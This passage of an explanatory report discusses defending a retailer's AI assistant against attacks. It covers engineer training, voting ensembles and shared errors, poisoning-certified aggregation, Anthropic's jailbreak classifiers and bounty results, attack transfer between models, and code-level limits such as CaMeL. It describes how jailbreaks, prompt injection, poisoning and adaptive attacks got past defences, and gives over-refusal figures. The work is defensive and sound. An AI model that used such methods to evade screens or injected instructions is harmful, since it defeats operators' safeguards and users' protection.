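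These results apply only partly to engineers. Lain attributes falling for phishing mainly to a lack of attention, whereas an engineer designing a database login has hours to think and can consult a colleague, so training might help engineers more. But an employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email finds out within seconds, while an engineer may not discover for a year that the assistant could read too many orders. The lesson about reminders seems to apply best, because a question about untrusted text in the form engineers fill in before each release would reach them when they can act on it.

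There is little evidence on how training affects actual incidents. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Organisations that provide more training probably also spend more on other protection, so the training may not be why they had fewer incidents.

### Making the safe choice the easy one

A company can make a mistake harder to commit instead of teaching every engineer to avoid it. The retailer could write one small program that returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and require every application to read orders through it. Even an engineer who had never heard of prompt injection could not then accidentally give the assistant every customer's orders. Many of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted built-in defences like this.

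The contest gives this approach some support. Teams that kept their security checks in one place made about 36% as many mistakes as teams that repeated them around the program. One team wrote its access check four times, found an error in one copy and didn't correct the other three. Votipka and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of web applications, in which automatic protections prevented flaws but the programming language had no detectable effect.

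Defaults can be unsafe, however. Two teams used libraries for encrypted connections that didn't verify who was connecting unless the programmer switched that check on, and the documentation didn't mention this. People also switch off safe defaults, as another team did when it disabled a database's protection against tampering to make its program faster, perhaps believing that a second check remained. Even teams with well-designed encryption tools often used them wrongly.

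For phishing, Ho and colleagues think technical measures would probably give a better return than training. A password manager fills in a password only on the correct website, so it protects an employee who hasn't noticed that the address is wrong. A hardware security key, which staff plug in or tap to log in, gives similar protection against some attacks. The comparison with training is a judgement, because their trial didn't test either measure.

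Agent add-ons show why tools alone aren't enough. The scanner in the Tacoma activity flagged the planted risk in all three skills without anyone needing training. But a person still had to decide whether automatic reminders were worth the risk, and to think of saving them in a separate file that the agent doesn't treat as instructions. Somebody also has to design the defaults. A retailer with 50 engineers might do best to train three of them thoroughly, have those three build and review the shared tools, and give everyone else a short introduction and someone to ask.

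### Cost and shelf life

A short course mainly requires working time. The Tacoma activity takes two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, so 50 engineers would spend 100 to 150 hours on it, plus the instructor's time. Its materials are free, which removes one obstacle for companies that can't find a suitable course. A 24-week sequence is a much longer commitment. Phishing simulations also take up the time of the staff who run them, and other studies that Ho and colleagues review report stress and fatigue among employees.

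A company has to pay for training repeatedly, because staff forget what they learn and new staff arrive untrained. In studies of security awareness courses, scores on knowledge tests had returned to their earlier level after four or five months, and in one study after a month. Engineers who use a lesson every week may remember it longer, but those who design one AI application a year probably won't.

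The subject also changes, which is why CoSAI plans to keep revising its guidance. Fixed tricks for disguising forbidden requests have almost stopped working on the newest models, so a course that teaches them would leave engineers worried about the wrong things. General principles stay useful for longer. A rule that text from outside must never be able to trigger a powerful command would have covered the Bulbasaur document, and it still applies when that particular attack fails on the next model.

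Training is still a reasonable purchase. A few hours per engineer costs little compared with a serious leak, and companies that have to train staff under the EU's AI Act will spend some of that time anyway. The evidence supports using it for exercises with feedback and for the less obvious dangers. There is little support for postponing technical protections until everyone has taken the course.

### A trial that would measure the effect

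A useful trial of security training would count flaws in systems that companies release. It would have to assign whole teams at random, because trained engineers may pass on what they learned to their colleagues. Outside testers would then spend the same number of hours on each team's next release without knowing which teams had taken the course. They should count distinct weaknesses rather than successful attack prompts, and record how serious each weakness is. The researchers would also have to check that the trained teams didn't have fewer flaws just because they released fewer features.

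The number of teams depends on how much the systems differ. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 threshold is

n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

where *n* is the number of teams in each group, *s* the standard deviation of the number of flaws per system, and *d* the reduction that the researchers want to detect. Suppose untrained teams' systems have six serious flaws on average, with a standard deviation of three. Detecting a reduction of a quarter, or 1.5 flaws, would take 64 teams in each group. A reduction of a tenth would take 400.

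Researchers could also use the same 128 teams to test safer tools, by giving 32 teams the course, 32 the tools, 32 both and 32 neither. They could then compare all 64 teams that took the course with the 64 that didn't, and do the same for the tools. They would need many more teams to find out whether the course still helps teams that have the tools.

Testing each of the 128 systems for 40 hours would take 5,120 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Repeating the tests on new releases a year later would show whether the effect of the course had faded, and would double that time. No single retailer has 128 teams building AI applications, so an industry association, a large software company or a government would have to organise the trial. Offering the course to the comparison group after the second round would make it easier to persuade companies to join.

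## Combining several models so that no single one decides

Some of a company's models will make mistakes that an attacker can use, however well it trains its engineers. Participant B4 in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues therefore suggested layering different models. The retailer could have three models judge each refund claim instead of one. The benefit depends on how the retailer combines their answers, and even more on whether the models make the same mistakes.

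### Voting, averaging and checking in sequence

In a majority vote, each model classifies the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three models check refund claims this way, an attacker has to fool two of them to get a false claim approved.

Most models produce a score and not just a verdict, and averaging the scores uses that extra information. But one extreme score can outweigh the rest. If positive scores mean "suspicious", two models might give a claim +2 each while an attacker manipulates the third into giving it −10. The average is −2, so the claim passes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that an attacker can exploit this by concentrating on a single model. Using the middle score, here +2, prevents this.

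In sequential checking, a claim goes from one model to the next, and any of them can stop it. This makes it harder for an attacker to get through, but it also gives each model a chance to stop an honest customer's claim by mistake. The process is also slow, and putting the fastest model first saves little time because nearly all claims are honest and have to pass all three models anyway.

### What shared mistakes do to the arithmetic

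Say each of the three checkers misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one checker doesn't make a miss by another more likely, all three miss the same attack with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now let 5% of attacks fool all three, while each checker still misses 10% in total. Each then misses 5 of the remaining 95 in every hundred, and the share that gets past all three is

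0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 5%, fifty times as many as before. Testing the checkers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each still misses 10%.

The table compares the rules. For honest messages, it assumes that each checker wrongly flags 1% and that these errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, 5% fool all three | Honest messages blocked per 10,000 |
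|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Three checkers, any one can block | 0.1% | 5.0% | 297 |
| Three checkers, two must agree to block | 2.8% | 5.8% | 3 |

When three checkers share errors, the two rules for combining them miss almost the same share of attacks, but letting any checker block a message stops about a hundred times as many honest customers. Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Ten independent checkers would miss one attack in ten billion, but if 5% of attacks fool all ten, the group misses at least 5%.

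Even the 5% may be too optimistic, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random. An attacker who finds one that fools all the checkers can reuse it and share it.

A company can measure how often two checkers miss the same attacks by collecting attacks that got past one and running them on the other. If each checker misses 10% of attacks, and the second misses half of those that got past the first, the pair misses 10% × 50% = 5% of attacks, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

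### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers had this problem with ordinary software long before machine learning. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two early uses. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. The retailer could similarly pass a refund claim to staff when its models disagree. Comparing outputs only catches a mistake if the programs or models don't all make it.

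To find out how often they do, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

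Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Different students had misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and several students remembered only one of these. Knight and Leveson found that each shared fault they analysed involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain these faults. They suggest that some parts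 of any problem are harder than others, and that testing may remove unusual faults more readily than common ones.

The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

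Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tested 48 programs in three programming languages on a million inputs. Shape of Code calculated that if failures had been independent, at least two of the Pascal programs would have failed together on about 6 inputs. They actually did so on 426 inputs. The figures for Rust were almost the same, and for Python they were 57 expected and 424 observed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

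Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and three programs that decided by majority failed 131 times. With independent failures, a group of three would have failed less than once:

3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45

A company that only wants fewer accidental errors may be satisfied with removing two thirds of them, especially now that AI has lowered the cost of producing extra versions. The result is weaker evidence about security, because the inputs were random and an attacker would search for the 131 inputs that still caused errors.

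### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models that learn from data could share errors for similar reasons, because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

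Buying models from different companies helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other. More accurate models made fewer errors but had a larger share of them in common, even if their designs and developers were different.

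A buyer may not be able to tell which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 models gave the same answer to one question, and 36 did so on six others. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed.

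The agreement figures also don't directly show how often two checkers will both be wrong about the same message, which is what a company like the retailer needs to know. A checker that can only answer "attack" or "harmless" has just one way to be wrong about a message, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. Only a test on the retailer's own kind of messages can measure how often that happens.

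When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader. A retailer that uses one model to review another's decisions on refund claims could have the same problem.

### Ensembles against evasion attacks

Attackers can look for mistakes that the models share. In a white-box evasion attack on an image classifier, a program calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error, makes those changes and repeats the calculation. To attack an ensemble, the program can combine the errors of all the members and search for one image that fools enough of them to change the ensemble's decision.

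An attacker who can't see inside the ensemble can build a similar model, alter an image to fool it, and hope the image also fools the ensemble. Researchers say an attack transfers when it is made for one model and also works on another.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and broke three combinations. One of these runs a classifier on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, their attack had to change the image 23% more to beat this combination than to beat the colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, it needed a smaller change to beat the combination than to beat the colour reduction.

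Warren He and colleagues combined three detectors that different researchers had developed, and blocked an image if any of them raised an alarm. An attack on this system had to change the image 60% more than an attack on an unprotected classifier, but people still couldn't see the change. Attacks made to fool one detector also fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time, which the researchers think helps explain the weak result.

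If ensembles fail because their members make the same mistakes, training the members to differ might solve the problem. Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several networks together and rewarded them for differing in the scores they gave to wrong answers. They left the correct answer out of this reward so that the networks could differ without becoming less accurate. Their strongest ensemble reportedly classified 48% of images correctly under attack.

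Much of the apparent robustness in that test came from attacks that stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that some of the attacks had run for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Adding a different type of attack and repeating it brought it to 0%.

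They also broke two ensembles whose networks differed in other ways. In the first, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the answers together formed a code for the label. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The second took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

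In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble out of a single network. It takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of its intermediate layers. They had found that when an attack changes the network's final answer for a picture of a dog to "car", many intermediate layers still predict "dog". To stop one layer from dominating, they ranked the layers' adjusted scores for each answer and used the score at a fixed place in the ranking instead of the average. Without any training on attack examples, the network reportedly classified 72% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

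Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code. It classified 62% and 48% of images correctly under the same standard attack. They suspected that the random noise and the unusual way of combining scores were giving the attack misleading gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. So they calculated their attacks on a version that averaged the scores, repeated each calculation with different noise, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 11% and 14%.

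Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images from each set, but the drop is far too large to be chance. In the first version of their paper, a bug let the attack change images by up to ten times the agreed limit, which made the defence look even weaker. Fort found the bug, and the 11% and 14% come from the corrected test.

According to Zhang and colleagues, later attacks have broken every defence of this kind that is supported only by experiments, except those that train on attack examples. A different method, randomised smoothing, gives a guarantee against small changes to an image, but the guarantee holds only with high probability. It runs one model on perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of the image and combines the answers, so each decision takes about 1,000 times as much computing.

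### Transfer between language models in 2025 and 2026

Attacks also transfer between current language models. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models. These attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, though there were only 44 of them.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of what a second model would add. If the retailer's assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a second model from the competition had to approve each action, the second model would have stopped between 19% and 56% of those 44 attacks. Even the weakest model resisted more than 91% of all attempts, but that figure overstates the protection because most of those attempts were much weaker than these 44.

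Adding a robust model to a weak one helps more. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. But the robust model then provides most of the protection, so the retailer might do nearly as well by using it alone.

Dziemian and colleagues attacked the models one at a time, and the tests by Ron and by Kim involved no attackers. These studies therefore don't show how well a voting group of current language models would withstand an attacker who adapts to the whole group. Such an attacker would probably do better than one whose attacks on a single model happen to transfer to the others.

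A check that works differently from the model may share fewer of its weaknesses. For example, if ordinary program code searches each reply for other customers' addresses, an attacker can't stop the search with a persuasive message, but a message that works on the first language model may also work on a second one used as the check.

### A vote with a guarantee against poisoning

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives an ensemble a mathematical guarantee against poisoning by letting each training example influence only one model. The guarantee does not assume that the models' errors are independent.

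One defence divides the training data into separate parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. For images, the number is the sum of the pixel values. Because the number depends only on the example itself, an attacker who adds one example can't move any others to a different part. A separate model is then trained on each part, and the answer with the most votes wins.

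Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so at most one model changes its vote. If that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two votes. Ignoring ties, the number of added or removed examples that can't change the result is therefore at least

(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose the retailer trains 230 small classifiers on past refund claims. If 150 of them call a new claim suspicious and 80 call it honest, the bound is (150 − 80)/2 = 35. Switching 35 votes would produce a tie at 115 each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the possible answers, so the exact bound is 34 if that order favours "honest".

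Altering an existing training example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, perhaps in a different part of the data. The result in the worked example would therefore withstand 35 planted claims or 17 altered ones. The bound differs for each new claim, and a close vote gets almost no protection.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoning. It doesn't cover ordinary evasion attacks, so a false claim that fools most of the 230 classifiers gets through even if nobody has touched the training data.

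Someone who can submit hundreds of claims from one account can plant 35 without much difficulty. The retailer could limit the effect by putting all claims from the same account into the same part. Each account could then affect only one classifier, however many claims it submitted, and the attacker would need more than 35 accounts.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column shows how many added or removed training images the method can provably tolerate for at least half of the test images.

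| Images | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

For comparison, an ordinary ensemble that Pang and colleagues trained on the same photo dataset got 94% right, though it used a different kind of network. Few companies would give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy to withstand nine poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. The trade-off looks more reasonable for the digits, which are much easier to learn.

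Using more models raises the largest possible lead but leaves less training data for each one. With 250 models, each learned from only about 200 photographs, and the guarantee was weaker than with 50 models.

Training many models takes less computing than might be expected, because each one processes little data. The 1,200 digit-recognition models took about 20 seconds each on one graphics processor, or 6.6 hours in total, and several processors could share the work. More of the computing comes after training, because every decision requires running all 1,200 models.

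The company loses much less accuracy if an attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need dividing up. On the photographs, 1,000 models trained this way got 89% right and tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. This could suit a company that pays outsiders to label its data, but it wouldn't help the retailer, whose customers write the claims themselves.

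*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on what any defence against poisoning can achieve. If the conjecture is right and the models need as few examples as possible to learn, both voting methods are already within a constant factor of that limit, and there may not be much more to gain.

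The method suits the retailer's refund classifier better than its support assistant. Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost far too much, and replies written by separate models rarely match closely enough to form a majority. Even for the classifier, the guarantee covers only the data the retailer has divided. If all 230 classifiers started from the same outside model, a backdoor in it could affect every vote.

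## Screening what goes into and comes out of a language model

Companies usually put checks around a single language model instead of running several that vote. Some of these checks are screening models and others are ordinary code, and each can stop an attack at a different point.

### One request, four layers

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant where a parcel is and whether it can go to a different address. An input check reads the message first. The main model, whose developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, then looks up the order, reads the gift note and drafts a reply. An output check reads the draft. If the model also proposes changing the delivery address, program code allows or blocks the change.

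| Layer | What it has that the others lack | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The message, before the main model has done anything with it | Text that the model retrieves later, such as the gift note |
| Main model's refusal training | The conversation, the retailer's instructions and the retrieved text, all together | Attacks that manipulate the main model, because the same model does the work and the refusing |
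| Output check | The actual reply, however the attacker obtained it | Replies that are harmful only in the light of the request; actions the model has already taken |
| Limits on tools | The exact action, the order number and the identity of the logged-in customer | Harmful text, because the model needs no tool to write it |

As with voting models, extra layers add little if the same attacks fool all of them. They can also fail to cover part of the system. *AgentRedBench* describes four well-known screening systems whose developers trained them on chat-style text and not on what tools return to an agent, so a screen that works well on customers' messages may do worse on gift notes. (*AgentRedBench* (2026) introduces a screen trained for that second job.)

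Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) found in *Gandalf the Red* that defences inside the main model, such as extra instructions, can make its answers less useful even when it refuses nothing. Counting refusals misses this loss, so they suggest also comparing the length of replies with and without the defence.

### How Anthropic trains its screens

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its screens, which are meant to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

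A language model without refusal training writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies. Software translates and rewords these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless examples and train two screening models, one for requests and one for replies. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

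Users see a reply while Claude is still writing it, so the output check has to run during the writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the check had flagged a reply. One participant who seemed to have got past the screens had actually benefited from this error.

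### What the first version achieved

The first test was a contest to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a method that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

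Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its refusal training and 4.4% of the time with the screens added. The screens increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

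Another test measured the layers separately, on a sample of the contest's prompts. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input check cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output check as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the screens.

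These percentages come from fixed collections of attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't repair the screens during the week, so they had some help that a criminal wouldn't have.

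### The 2026 successor

The original screens judged requests and replies separately, so a reply could pass as harmless even when the request showed that it wasn't. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with one check that reads both. Attackers who disguise their requests and replies also get worse answers from the model. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one such method and to 32% with another.

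The combined check used 50% more compute than the original pair, so the researchers put a check that uses less compute in front of it. This first check sends whatever it flags to the combined check instead of refusing it outright, so many false alarms are acceptable.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. As Claude processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

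score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where *b* is a constant. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. Claude has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe costs very little. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate screening model.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate screening model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, two separate screening models gave more similar scores than the probe and the screening model did. This suggests that the probe and the screening model share fewer mistakes.

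The table compares the versions. A serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Computing cost relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
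| Cheap check, then a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better check | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence for better security is weaker, although the final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. If it were no better than the original design, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, but there would still be a more than 10% chance of finding one or none. More convincingly, the three newer versions together had fewer than half as many flaws per attempt as the original. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and considerable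 effort.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the small 2025 sample. Compared with the original design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but finding them has become harder, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time an expert needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. AISI links this progress to extra layers of defence, including Anthropic's screens, and to faster repairs. It found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks.

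Protection also varies by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI, a speaker said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. A retailer that buys access to a well-guarded model therefore shouldn't assume that the model's screens will catch a fraudulent refund claim.

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models using FAR.AI's automated toolkit. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The toolkit did find universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at costs of about $58 and $278, according to the accompanying technical report, *AI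 Security Leaderboard* (2026).

These amounts are for an attacker with little expertise, and a skilled one could probably do better. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered system that stopped every attack in an ordinary test, but an attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71% of the time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. AISI's testers needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

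### Ten million requests

Even a very accurate screen mostly blocks harmless requests if attacks are rare. Suppose an operator receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its screen catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. The screen blocks

0.95 × 100 = 95 attacks

0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests

Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are attacks. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for attacks to make up half of blocked requests.

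The next table shows what would happen to the same 10 million requests if the refusal rates from Anthropic's tests were false positive rates and each screen caught 95 attacks.

| Refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025 prototype) | 4.4 million | 46,000 |
| 0.38% (practical version, 2025) | 38,000 | 400 |
| 0.05% (2026 successor) | 5,000 | 53 |

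Some people run into far more of these blocks than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and the probe in the 2026 system was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. A chemistry teacher might be blocked every week, while most users never are.

The chance of at least one block also grows over a conversation, so Pfister and colleagues measure the share of users' sessions that finish without a block. If a session contains 20 harmless requests, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 2% of such sessions will include at least one wrongful block.

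### What operators do about false alarms

One answer is to check flagged requests a second time. Anthropic tested its 2026 system in a shadow deployment, in which the screens run on real traffic without affecting the replies. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 of 10 million requests, to the screen that uses more compute. The system would have refused about 5,000 of these, so the second check cleared about 99% of the requests the probe had flagged.

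Operators can also respond to an alarm with something milder than a refusal. The retailer's assistant could give general information about deliveries, ask the customer to log in again, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. With 10,000 messages a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, staff would spend about 20 minutes a day reviewing ten or so false alarms, at two minutes each. At the same rates, a company with 10 million requests a day would need more than 300 hours of staff time, so it would have to automate most of these decisions.

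The right threshold depends on how much harm an attack would do. In the example with 10 million requests, the screen blocks 105 harmless requests for each attack it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if an average attack does more than 105 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. Instructions for a chemical weapon easily pass that test, and a rude poem doesn't. Pfister and colleagues write the trade-off as

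value = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usability

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usability. They also suggest counting severe and likely attacks more heavily. The retailer could use a strict threshold for messages that might expose addresses and a lenient one for bad language.

Operators don't always reduce false alarms over time. Montti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new screen that might wrongly flag harmless requests.

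A user's history can help separate attackers from honest customers who set off an alarm by accident. Pfister and colleagues propose limiting how many alarms a session may raise before the system blocks it. Someone looking for a way past the screen will usually set off many, while most honest customers set off none. The chemistry teacher is again the exception, so a person should review such cases before the company closes an account.

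### Limits that don't depend on judging text

An attacker can keep searching for a text that a screening model misjudges, as Nasr and colleagues did with all four screening models they tested. But code that restricts what a language model can do doesn't have to decide whether a text is malicious.

The simplest restriction is to require the user's approval before any risky action. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, examined seven AI tools, mostly for programmers, that can connect to outside software. Several ask for approval before they run a command, and some confine what they run to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. But users get tired of clicking and approve requests in batches, and attackers can hide part of a command where the screen cuts it off. Huang and colleagues rated the risk as low to medium for Claude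 Desktop, medium to high for the code editor Cursor and high for the coding assistant Cline. These ratings are their own judgements, based partly on published reports of flaws.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, relies less on the user's attention. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line:

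1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the necessary steps.
2. The second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the values the program needs. It can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before every action, it checks the company's rules, for example that a customer's address may go only to that customer.

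An instruction in a gift note to refund the order to a stranger's account has no effect, because the program was complete before either model read the note. It contains no refund step, and the note can't add one. This guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no errors and the company wrote the right rules.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the assistant's answers are true, so a false delivery date in the gift note could still end up in the reply. CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. The retailer can't assume this, so it needs access control to block customers' requests for somebody else's order.

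In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, the agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Some users will see more approval requests, because the interpreter requires approval whenever the rules don't clearly allow an action.

Another group of researchers described six design patterns for agents in 2025, one of which covers systems like CaMeL. They all keep untrusted text from triggering consequential actions. Four of the others would work like this at the retailer:

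| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What it could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
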